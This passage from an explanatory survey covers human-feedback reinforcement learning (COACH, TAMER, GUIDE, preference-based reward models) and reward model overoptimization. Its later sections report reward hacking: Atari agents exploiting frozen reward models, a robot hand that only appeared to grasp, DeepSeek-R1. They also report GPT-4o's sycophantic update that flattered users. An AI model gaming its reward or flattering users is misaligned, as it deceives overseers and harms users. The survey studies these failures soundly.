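where α is the step size and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in parameter space that most increases the probability of the action. Praise makes the action more likely, disapproval makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the fact that the agent takes its favourite actions more often and would otherwise update them more often too.

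The policy gradient theorem implies that this rule raises the expected return on average if h equals Q(s, a). It also does so if h equals the advantage, because the action probabilities in a state sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero and the V(s) term vanishes from the average update. COACH therefore converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, if trainers signal the advantage. They can't do so exactly, because they don't see the agent's policy and have to infer it from its behavior.

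MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER and Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns Q from rewards, on a small simulated grid with computer-generated feedback. COACH did best when the feedback was the exact advantage. TAMER never improved in 29% of 99 runs, and Q-learning was still failing after 100 episodes in 14%. When the feedback instead marked correct actions by a fixed standard, TAMER did slightly better than COACH. The 29% figure probably overstates how often TAMER fails, because the update rule printed for it in this test adds each signal to a running total, whereas Knox and Stone's rule moves the prediction towards the signal.

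The convergence result also has limits. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) point out in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH leaves out the discount factor and so behaves as if distant rewards counted in full. COACH can settle on a poor policy if the trainer signals immediate rewards, or only whether each action was correct. Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ, and they prove that it converges for both kinds of feedback and for feedback that signals the advantage.

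### The robot that unlearned "stay"

MacGlashan and colleagues then trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. The trainer, one of the paper's authors, gave feedback of +1, +4 or −1 with a Nintendo Wii controller.

At that speed, a feedback signal has to apply to many past actions. COACH handles this with an eligibility trace, a running sum of past gradients in which older ones are multiplied by a factor λ at every step. For ordinary signals, λ was 0.95, so an action lost half its weight in about half a second. For +4, λ was 0.9999, so the same loss took nearly four minutes and one strong reward could reinforce a whole sequence of actions.

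COACH learned all five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned to follow a ball, hide from it, and keep a set distance from it, but failed at the two behaviours that the trainer built up from parts. In one, the robot had to travel back and forth between the ball and a cylinder, and TAMER lost some of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder. In the other, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then rewarded the whole trip with a +4.

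To find the cause of the forgetting, the researchers built a case that reproduced it every time. They used TAMER to train the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, using many rapid rewards that added up to a large signal, and to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. When it saw both objects, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once for this, and it then drove forward.

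The reward was smaller than TAMER predicted. Say its prediction, Ĥ, was 3 for staying and 2.5 for driving forward. A reward of +1 for staying gives an error of 1 − 3 = −2. With a step size of 0.5, the prediction for staying falls to 2, so the agent now favors driving forward even though the trainer praised it for staying. In COACH, any positive signal makes the rewarded action more likely. TAMER would fail this way with a trainer whose praise fades, but not with one who always gives the same amount.

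The study was a demonstration in which a single expert trainer deliberately gave less praise over time, as COACH assumes trainers do. It shows convincingly how TAMER can fail, but not how often it would fail with ordinary users.

### Deep COACH

Arumugam and colleagues extended COACH to raw images in 2019. Deep COACH's policy is a neural network with a pre-trained encoder like Deep TAMER's and two small trainable layers on top. In the two Minecraft tasks described earlier, walking to a gold block and patrolling a room, it learned satisfactory behaviour in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 signals. The original COACH, with a linear policy on the same encoded images, failed at both.

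The trainers gave fewer signals as the agent improved, and almost none once it was patrolling correctly. Arumugam and colleagues interpret this as policy dependence. This evidence is weaker than the dog experiment, because most of the early signals were disapprovals, and a trainer with a fixed standard would also disapprove less as the agent made fewer mistakes.

Deep COACH brings back part of the problem that COACH was meant to avoid. To get more out of each signal, it stores short stretches of behaviour with the feedback that ended them and trains on them repeatedly. It multiplies each old gradient by the action's current probability divided by its probability at the time. This corrects for changes in the agent, but the trainer might now give different feedback for the same action. If an action's probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.8, the two-action formula above implies that praise for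 it should have fallen to a quarter, yet the stored feedback remains +1. Replayed updates sometimes made the agent lose its patrol route, though it nearly always recovered after a few more updates.

COACH has no predictor that can go out of date, but its policy stops changing when the trainer leaves, because it learns only while a person is watching. That is acceptable for a task that takes 15 minutes to teach, but not for one that takes days of practice.

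### Recent tests of shifting and biased feedback

The largest recent test uses recordings of 50 people who rated agents continuously, from −1 to 1, in three simulated games. The recordings come from the study behind *GUIDE*, a system in which a predictor takes over the rating after the person leaves. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) used an image-recognition network to find clips that looked alike but came from different points in a session. The same person often gave near-identical clips very different ratings. This inconsistency was clear in treasure hunt and hide and seek, and weaker in bowling.

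Inconsistent ratings could be random noise instead of a changing standard. Ji and Chen tested a remedy that helps to distinguish the two. They trained their predictor only on which of two clips the person had rated higher, and compared clips only within windows of 10 consecutive ratings, or 5 seconds. Each window yields 45 pairs, and a difference of less than 5% of the scale counts as a tie. If a trainer has become stricter by a fixed amount, every rating in the window falls by that amount and the comparisons stay the same. Agents did noticeably worse when the predictor was trained on comparisons from across the whole session. If the inconsistency were purely random noise, the time between two ratings should not have mattered.

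Agents trained on these comparisons beat *GUIDE*, which predicts the ratings themselves, in all three games when the feedback came from the 15 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests. With feedback from all 50 people, they did slightly worse than *GUIDE* in the treasure hunt. Comparing nearby ratings can correct for a drifting standard, but not for careless ratings.

A robot's appearance may bias feedback too. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, had 14 people judge recordings of a robot arm that sometimes failed its task. The robot's screen showed either a cuter face, with large eyes set low, or a less cute one, with small eyes set high. People gave the cuter robot 2.65 positive signals for every negative one, compared with 1.71 for the other, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.061). Eggers and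 colleagues also tried a version of TAMER that randomly turns some praise into disapproval when a trainer seems too generous. This version measures generosity against a programmed reward, which training by approval is supposed to make unnecessary.

### Refitting the predictor, or telling it about the policy

Predictors can still be used when feedback changes, and the simplest way is to refit them. Shah and colleagues argue that TAMER could in principle keep up with changing feedback if it keeps updating, since the action with the highest current advantage is always a sensible one to take. In their grid-world simulation, however, TAMER had difficulty with advantage feedback. *CueLearner* (2025) describes refitting in separate rounds. A feedback model is fitted to a trainer's signals about an existing policy and used to refine that policy's actions, then refitted with new signals on the refined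 actions. This keeps the predictor's training data close to the behaviour it has to judge. The trainer can rest between rounds but has to return for each one.

The other response is to make the policy an input, so that the predictor estimates H(s, a, π) instead of H(s, a). The signals from the improving and steady groups would then no longer conflict, because they would belong to different policies. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for comparisons between recorded stretches of behaviour, labelling each recording with the policy that produced it. In the paper's example, which of two states looks better depends on whether the data come from a weak policy or an optimal one. Without labels, a model has to treat the contradiction as random. The paper reports significantly better results with labels on simulated robot tasks.

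Their model scores behaviour by how far it falls short of the optimal policy, so the score can never rise above zero. It accounts for differences between learners but not for a trainer who praises a badly behaved dog for becoming mediocre. A predictor for live feedback would also need to model at least the trainer's changing standard. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) propose treating feedback as dependent on the interface, the agent and the person's state, including how exhausted they are.

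Each added input also requires data. A trainer can only judge the policies they have watched, so a predictor that takes the policy as an input has examples only up to the skill level the agent had reached when the trainer left. If the agent improves beyond that level, the predictor has to extrapolate how the trainer's standard would have changed.

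## Training after the human leaves: DQN-TAMER and GUIDE

A TAMER agent's policy stops changing when the trainer leaves. But many tasks have a programmed reward, even if it is only a bonus for reaching the goal, and an agent can keep learning from that alone. DQN-TAMER and GUIDE both combine approval with programmed reward. In DQN-TAMER, the approval predictor influences the agent's choice of action, and this influence fades with time. In GUIDE, the predictor replaces the trainer, and its output becomes part of the reward that the agent maximizes.

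### Four ways to combine approval with programmed reward

In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Knox and Stone tried to combine TAMER's fast start with the better final performance of ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained Ĥ first and then used it to help an algorithm that learns from programmed reward (the "MDP reward" of the title). They tried eight ways of doing this on Mountain Car, and four were largely effective. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012), they tested those four again on Mountain Car and on Cart Pole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright.

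In the table, R is the programmed reward, Q is the agent's estimate of the return, and β sets how much Ĥ counts.

| Technique | How the agent uses Ĥ |
|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Learns from R(s, a) + βĤ(s, a) instead of R(s, a) |
| Q augmentation | Uses Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a) both to choose actions and to update Q |
| Action biasing | Uses Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a) only to choose actions |
| Control sharing | Takes the action with the highest Ĥ with probability β, and otherwise follows Q |

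Action biasing and control sharing did best. On both tasks, they beat the frozen TAMER policy and the unaided algorithm in total reward and final performance. Q augmentation came next and reward shaping last. On Cart Pole, reward shaping made no significant difference even with the best β.

Knox and Stone conclude that Ĥ helps most when it directly influences the choice of action without changing the estimates of return. If Ĥ is high for a bad action, an agent using action biasing takes that action, receives a poor programmed reward, and lowers its Q value. With reward shaping, the mistaken approval is part of the reward, so it raises Q. DQN-TAMER uses action biasing, while GUIDE uses reward shaping.

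### DQN-TAMER: advice that fades

DQN-TAMER trains two neural networks separately. One is Deep TAMER's Ĥ, fitted to the trainer's signals. The other is a DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, which estimates the return from the programmed reward. The agent then chooses

π(s) = argmaxₐ [α_q Q̂(s, a) + α_h Ĥ(s, a)].

Both weights start at 1, and the algorithm multiplies α_h by 0.9999 at every step. With α_h = 0 the agent is an ordinary DQN, and with α_q = 0 it is Deep TAMER.

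Suppose an agent is in a maze where each step gives a reward of −0.01 and reaching the goal gives 1. The right move is east, with a Q̂ of 0.95. Going north wastes two steps, one out and one back, so its Q̂ is 0.93. The trainer mistakenly approved of going north, and Ĥ is 0.8 for north and −0.4 for east. At first, north has a combined score of 1.73 and east has 0.55. East scores higher only once 1.2 × α_h falls below 0.02, which takes about 41,000 steps.

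The weight halves about every 6,900 steps. In the experimental maze, the agent started five cells from the goal, so a competent agent taking five steps per episode would need nearly 1,400 episodes to halve the weight. A mistake in Ĥ can therefore affect behaviour long after the trainer has left, although it never enters Q̂ and eventually loses its influence.

In the live-training version of their 2012 method, Knox and Stone increase Ĥ's influence in the parts of the task where the trainer has recently given feedback and slowly reduce it elsewhere. DQN-TAMER instead applies a single weight everywhere, including in states the trainer never saw.

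### A simulated trainer that leaves after 30 episodes

Most of the evidence for DQN-TAMER comes from a simulated trainer, a short program that gave +1 if a move brought the agent closer to its target, measured in rows plus columns, and −1 otherwise. The program applied the same rule to every algorithm and took no human time, so the researchers could average 30 runs for each result.

The researchers then made this trainer less reliable. Each signal arrived zero, one or two steps late, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, while the learning algorithm assumed that all three delays were equally likely. The program also dropped signals at random, at a rate the researchers varied. To test what happened when the trainer left, they stopped all feedback after 30 episodes.

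The two tasks were small grid worlds:

- **Maze** had 8 × 8 cells. In one version the agent knew its coordinates, and in a harder one it saw only the eight cells around it.
- **Taxi** had 5 × 5 cells. The agent had to collect a passenger from one of four places and deliver them to another. Each step cost 1, a correct delivery earned 20, and a wrong pick-up or delivery cost 10.

After the feedback stopped, DQN-TAMER did better in both tasks than Deep TAMER, a plain DQN, and a DQN that added the feedback to its reward. Deep TAMER stagnated, as expected of an agent that learns only from feedback. *DQN-TAMER* also reports that adding feedback to the reward helped a DQN in Maze when the feedback arrived immediately, but that delays erased the advantage. This agrees with Knox and Stone's low ranking of reward shaping.

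The simulated trainer's distance measure ignores walls, so it gives negative feedback on every detour, which probably affected the comparison. A Deep TAMER agent that learned this rule perfectly could get stuck behind a wall, whereas DQN-TAMER can learn from the programmed reward to go around it. Real trainers make mistakes too, so this is a fair test of the method. But the simulated trainer always applies the same rule, so the experiment doesn't show how DQN-TAMER copes with policy-dependent feedback.

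The researchers also used a person's facial expressions to train a small wheeled robot in a physical maze. A neural network read the face through a camera and counted a happy expression as +1 and an angry, fearful, sad, disgusted or contemptuous one as −1. It confused approval with disapproval about 15% of the time, but the robot still learned to find its way. If such errors are random, an action that always pleases the person gets an average signal of 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 instead of 1, so the ranking of actions stays the same. The demonstration had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the facial feedback helped.

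### GUIDE: a simulator takes the trainer's place

Trainers in GUIDE give ratings between −1 and 1 by hovering a mouse over a window instead of pressing keys. They can adjust the rating continuously, so every step gets one. Credit assignment is simpler than in Deep TAMER because GUIDE assumes a constant delay, shifting each rating back by two seconds in a bowling game and one second in two maze tasks. The researchers chose these values after trying the tasks themselves.

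The rating at step t then becomes a reward, which GUIDE adds to the one from the environment:

rₜ = rₜ(human) + rₜ(environment).

The agent learns from this sum with DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions such as choosing a point in the maze to head for. The discount factor is 0.99. Addition has the advantage of working with almost any reinforcement learning algorithm, whereas DQN-TAMER's rule compares every available action, which is impossible when there are infinitely many.

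While the person is rating, another neural network learns to predict the ratings from states and actions. *GUIDE* calls this approval predictor a human feedback simulator. The researchers held back one recording in five to detect overfitting. When the person leaves, the predicted rating Ĥ(s, a) replaces the human term in the sum, and training continues.

To test the method, the researchers recruited 50 adults who had no prior knowledge of the tasks or the algorithm. They allotted 10 minutes to human guidance and another 10 to simulated guidance. The three tasks were:

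- **Bowling**, a modified version of the Atari game with 10 rolls per episode and one point for each pin.
- **Find Treasure**, a maze that the agent can see only where it has already explored. The treasure pays 10, every step costs 1, and an episode lasts at most 15 seconds.
- **Hide-and-Seek**, in which the agent must catch a moving opponent in a maze, with the same rewards.

In Bowling, all methods performed about equally well. In the two maze tasks, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 percentage points higher than DDPG's without human feedback, and it reached DDPG's level in half the training time. GUIDE beat a continuous-action version of Deep TAMER by up to 50 points, though Deep TAMER had less information because it learned from feedback alone.

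The participants also took six short tests of skills such as reaction speed and mental rotation. The 15 with the highest scores trained better agents, which came closer to the performance of an agent that learned from a detailed reward written by experts. The researchers regarded that agent's performance as an approximate upper bound.

With 50 participants, this study is good evidence that ordinary people's ratings can speed up learning in these mazes. It is much stronger evidence than the usual study of live feedback, which has fewer than 10 participants and often uses its own authors as trainers.

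### How much the simulator contributed

These runs don't isolate the simulator's contribution, because every GUIDE agent had a person for the first half of training and the simulator for the second, while the DDPG agents had neither. Any lead GUIDE had at the end could come entirely from the first ten minutes. The researchers could have tested this by switching some GUIDE agents to the environment's reward alone after those ten minutes.

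The paper's ablation section plots the simulator's ratings for two recordings that the simulator had not seen, rather than showing what changes when a component is removed, as an ablation normally would. The ratings lie between 0.17 and 0.28 for the recording in which the agent earns the reward of 10, and between −0.41 and −0.27 for the other. The signs are sensible, but two examples can't establish that training on such ratings improves an agent.

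Another result suggests that much of GUIDE's gain came from the human phase. After only two minutes of feedback, GUIDE agents explored the treasure maze more efficiently than DDPG agents. Later in training, the two explored at similar rates.

Pref-GUIDE, the successor that turns ratings into comparisons, comes closer to a proper test. Ji and Chen started from GUIDE's saved agents at the moment the human left, changed only the predictor, and trained for another 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in the mazes. The differences in the results must therefore come from the predictors, which shows that a predictor's quality matters. The experiment doesn't show that GUIDE's original predictor was better than none, because no run continued without a predictor.

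Ji and Chen's best version combines many trainers. They fit a separate predictor to each of the 50 people and use each predictor to choose the better of two clips. If 35 of the 50 choose the first clip, that clip gets a score of 0.7, and a final predictor learns from these scores. Agents trained this way did about as well with feedback from all 50 people as with feedback from only the 15 highest scorers. In both maze tasks they beat the agents trained on the experts' detailed reward, so that reward was not an upper bound.

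The degree of agreement was useful, since performance fell when Ji and Chen recorded only which clip had won the majority. Pooling everyone's feedback to train a single predictor worked better in Bowling but not in the mazes, where people's ratings of similar behaviour conflicted more. Voting used 50 × 10 = 500 minutes of human feedback for each maze task, whereas a GUIDE agent needs only 10. It also can't remove a bias that most trainers share.

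In *CueLearner*, trainers use simple multiple-choice inputs to indicate how an action should be improved, and a model learns to give these corrections in new situations. A correction carries more information than a rating and takes less effort than demonstrating the right action. Like GUIDE, *CueLearner* also uses the environment's reward.

### What changes when predicted approval becomes reward

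A TAMER agent only compares predictions within each state, but a GUIDE agent adds them up over many steps. Adding them up can expose the GUIDE agent to the positive circuits that Knox and Stone found in Mountain Car.

Suppose an agent in some other task can walk in a circle that earns an average predicted approval of 0.4 a step. With a discount factor of 0.99, circling forever is worth

0.4 + 0.4 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.99² + … = 0.4 / (1 − 0.99) = 40.

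Reaching the goal pays 10 and ends the episode. The agent can also circle for n steps first and then collect the 10, which gives a return of

40 − 30 × 0.99ⁿ.

The return is 10 if the agent finishes at once, 15.5 if it finishes after 20 steps and 29 after 100. Every extra lap raises the return, so the best policy is never to finish. With a discount factor of 0.96, the return from circling forever would be exactly 10, and with 0.9 it would be only 4.

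This can happen even if the predictor makes no mistakes. The trainer may really approve of each step, perhaps because the agent is moving briskly or exploring.

In the tasks used to test GUIDE, an agent could not gain reward by looping forever. Each step in the mazes carries a penalty of 1, and the highest possible rating is also 1, so a step rated on that scale can't have a positive total reward. For example, a loop with an approval of 0.4 per step would lose 0.6 per step. Bowling always ends after 10 rolls. The study therefore provides little evidence of how GUIDE would behave in a task with neither a time penalty nor a fixed length.

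Such a penalty doesn't remove all distortion, though. For example, a 10-step route to the treasure might earn no approval while a 20-step route earns 0.65 a step. Ignoring discounting, the environment's reward alone is 10 − 10 = 0 for the short route and 10 − 20 = −10 for the long one. Adding approval raises the long route's total to −10 + 13 = 3, so the agent prefers it. The approval might reflect a real preference of the trainer's or just a habit of leaving the mouse on the positive side.

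Pref-GUIDE's predictors add another uncertainty because they are trained on comparisons, which determine only the differences between predictions. A predictor that rates everything 1 point higher fits the comparisons equally well, but in a task that the agent can prolong, the extra point would cancel a time penalty of 1.

### How common positive circuits are

In their maze study with live trainers, Knox and Stone found at least one positive circuit in 35 of the 42 approval models. Half of the trainers who gave more disapproval than approval still created one. All seven models without a positive circuit came from trainers who gave less than 0.63 units of approval per unit of disapproval.

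Some trainers seem to have noticed the problem and adapted. With discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most trainers gave more disapproval than approval, the reverse of the usual pattern. One participant in the group with a discount factor of 0.9 wrote that the reward key had little effect and that only punishment worked. A simulator can't adapt like this, so once the person has left, it keeps giving the same approval to the same steps, even if the agent starts walking in circles.

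The earlier remedy of returning the agent to the start after it reaches the goal worked well for an agent that could recalculate the value of every cell in the maze about 40 times per step. Knox and Stone then tried a planner better suited to large tasks, which mostly updates the values of places near the agent. With the same discount factor of 0.99, the agent using this planner took a median of 250 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 70 with the full planner.

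They suspect that positive feedback again caused the delay. Every value starts at zero, and approval raises the values of the places the planner updates most often. The agent therefore stays near familiar places, because they look better than distant ones. DDPG also learns only from steps the agent has taken, so GUIDE could have a similar problem in larger environments, although nobody has tested this.

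In a final experiment, Knox and Stone added a pit near the start, and both the pit and the goal ended the episode. This time the weaker planner was significantly more likely than the full planner to reach the goal 10 times (p = 0.0365). Knox and Stone think it did better because it was less likely to find the positive circuits that the full planner exploited.

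## Reward models learned from human comparisons

Pref-GUIDE turns people's ratings into comparisons after the session. Eight years earlier, Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people for comparisons directly in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They showed people pairs of short clips of an agent, trained a neural network to predict their choices, and trained the agent on the network's output alone. Researchers call an approval predictor used this way a reward model. Versions of this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), later became standard for training language models.

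### Turning choices into rewards

Each clip lasted one to two seconds. The person could pick either clip, declare a tie, or say that they couldn't compare the two, in which case the researchers discarded the pair. People took 3 to 5 seconds on average to answer. Meanwhile, the agent kept learning from the current reward model, new clips came from its latest behaviour, and the reward model kept training on the answers.

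The reward model outputs a reward r̂(s, a) for every step. Adding up these rewards over each clip gives two totals, S₁ and S₂. The Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians have used since 1952 to rank things from paired comparisons, converts the totals into the probability that a person prefers clip 1:

P(1 beats 2) = exp(S₁) / [exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)].

If the totals are 2 for clip 1 and 1 for clip 2, the model gives clip 1 a probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice, which is 0.31 if they pick clip 1 and 1.31 if they pick clip 2. The gradient on each total is also larger after the less likely choice, with a magnitude of 0.73 instead of 0.27.

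People sometimes press the wrong key even when one clip is plainly better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which changes the 0.73 to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.71. No choice can then have a predicted probability below 5%, so a single mistaken answer can't distort the model much.

As in Pref-GUIDE, the comparisons don't determine the zero point of the reward. Christiano and colleagues set the average reward to zero. They also removed variable-length episodes, because the end of an episode reveals information about the task, so the agent experienced each Atari game as one continuous episode. In this setup, adding a constant to every reward can't change which policy is best.

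The instructions were to choose the clip in which better things happen and to judge only what the clip showed. A choice is therefore meant to reflect what happens during the clip, so it is reasonable to add up the model's outputs over a long horizon. The agents used discount factors of 0.99 and 0.995. TAMER, by contrast, treats feedback as already including an action's later consequences.

### Results in Atari and simulated robots

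The Atari agents trained for 50 million steps. People compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, so they saw at most 275,000 of those steps, or 0.55%. Christiano and colleagues give the share as less than 1% in one version of their abstract and about 0.1% in the conference version.

On eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward, agents trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained with the programmed reward. In separate runs, a program supplied the comparisons by always choosing the clip with the higher programmed reward. With 1,400 of these synthetic comparisons, agents did slightly better than those trained with the programmed reward, perhaps because the reward model also gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a reward.

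Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. With 3,300 synthetic comparisons, agents came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. On Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a lot but never caught up. Human comparisons usually worked about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse. On Q*bert, an agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, a racing game, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, and the agent trained on their comparisons beat one that learned from the game's score with a similar algorithm.

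The method is attractive mainly because it works for tasks without a programmed reward. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which one of the paper's authors made in less than an hour. An Atari run cost about $25 in computing and about $36 in labelling at the US minimum wage, so labels were no longer the overwhelming expense. The evidence from human labels is limited, though, because each task had only one run and an author did the labelling for two of the robot tasks.

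### When the labels stop

In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout it, and the agents performed poorly. On Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and they kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

The failure happened because the clips came from an agent that behaved differently from the one the model later had to score. A beginner at Pong loses most points, so a reward model trained on its clips probably learns much more about losing than about winning. The agent then maximized the part of the true reward that the model had captured. Human error can't explain the failure, because all the labels in this test were synthetic.

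Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested a frozen reward model under more favorable conditions. They first trained agents on nine games using recordings of expert play and up to 6,800 comparisons collected throughout training. They then froze the reward model from the most successful run and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent's task should have been easier because the reward model had already learned from the play of both beginners and competent agents.

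The new agent did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than agents whose reward model was still learning. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Its predicted reward rose sharply while its game score collapsed, because it had found behaviour that the reward model overrated.

Ibarz and colleagues found that reward hacking persisted only when no new feedback was being added. When labelling continues, the annotator soon sees clips of the exploit and marks them down, and the reward model changes. Even then, the game score sometimes fell for a while as predicted reward rose, especially when labels were noisy. In most of these experiments, the annotator was a program with access to the game's score, so it recognized every exploit immediately, while a person might miss some.

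Human annotators also caused a problem by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, apparently to encourage it. This led to what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated fruitless behaviour that the reward model rated highly. These resemble the positive circuits that Knox and Stone found in Mountain Car, although here the reward model was learned from comparisons. Human labels led to clearly worse results than synthetic ones in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

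### Measuring overoptimization

The Atari results show that a frozen reward model can fail, but not how far a policy can be trained against one before it does. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Overoptimization means training so hard against a predictor that its score rises while real quality falls. Measuring it precisely with human raters would take very many labels, so they replaced the raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they call the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

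They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As they did so, they tracked the gold score, which counts as the truth in this experiment.

Under both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response the new policy gives, one takes the logarithm of how many times likelier the response has become than under the starting policy, and then averages over responses. The unit is the nat. With d as the square root of this divergence, two curves fit the gold score R:

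- **Best-of-n:** R = d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the initial gain and β how strongly overoptimization eats into it. Best-of-n has a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so the first curve is easy to work through. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, it gives:

| Responses per prompt (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
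| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak lies at d = α/(2β). Beyond it, drawing more responses raises the proxy score of the selected response but lowers its gold score. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. This is stronger evidence for the curve than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

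Larger proxies were more robust. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed and β shrank as the proxy grew. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), so cutting β from α/3 to α/4 moves the peak to a d 2.7 times as large and doubles its height.

More data also helped, but less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not improve it.

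Gao and colleagues tested policies of only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from optimization because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point as the smaller one's.

### Why the true score falls instead of levelling off

A proxy's errors might be random noise added to the true score. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise that happens to raise it. If the noise and the true score both follow bell curves with the same variance, the true score keeps rising at half the predicted rate. This kind of noise inflates the predicted gain, but it can't make the true score go down.

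Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers are better throughout that data, for example, the proxy learns to score longer answers higher, and optimization pushes the policy towards answers so long that extra length no longer improves them. The Pong agents' endless rallies fit this explanation, since the reward model had learned from very different play.

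The experiment leaves out errors in the labels themselves. The gold model's judgement is correct by definition, whereas a person may prefer a response that only looks good. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand from the 2017 project that learned to appear to grasp a ball. Fitting a reward model more accurately to such labels would not correct the errors in them.

### Evidence from 2024 to 2026

Some newer methods train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and they also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a result in which size again helped, with a model of 6.9 billion parameters overoptimizing less than one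 of 1 billion.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, filled the gap that Gao and colleagues had left on data. Their theory puts two ceilings on the achievable gain. A policy that drifts K nats from its starting point can gain at most σ√(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of quality among responses. The other ceiling comes from the comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the theory treats the quality of each response as an independent draw from a bell curve, so the data say nothing about any other response. The best of m such draws beats the average by roughly σ√(2 log m). Together, the two ceilings give

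gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the chance that a given response is relevant to the prompt at hand.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied M from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) fitted the peak gold score with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. Plain log M fitted almost as well (0.990), and √(log M) was clearly better only for the larger proxies. The trend held when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

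Either way, returns on extra labels diminish sharply, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises √(log M) by only 41%. The experiments selected or reweighted up to 8,192 responses per prompt, which in best-of-n sampling corresponds to about 8 nats, so they don't show what happens at greater distances or when reinforcement learning changes the policy.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports reward hacking during the development of that reasoning model. Reward from the learned helpfulness model rose while performance on complex reasoning got worse.

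A ChatGPT update in April 2025 shows a related failure. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version of GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and that the company began withdrawing it three days after release. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes weakened the main reward signal. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users may have liked the flattering answers when they clicked. If so, the signal accurately measured their momentary approval but was a poor measure of what OpenAI wanted. Gao and colleagues' experiment leaves out this kind of error.

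There is still no general theory of when a reward model is safe to optimize. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics, lists this among the field's most important open problems.

### Fresh labels

The Atari experiments suggest an obvious remedy, which is to keep labelling the agent's latest behaviour. Gao and colleagues' curve gives an estimate of the benefit. If training covers a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, every round gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). The total is

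R = d(α − β log d + β log k),

so relabelling adds βd log k, or about 1.39βd for four rounds. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

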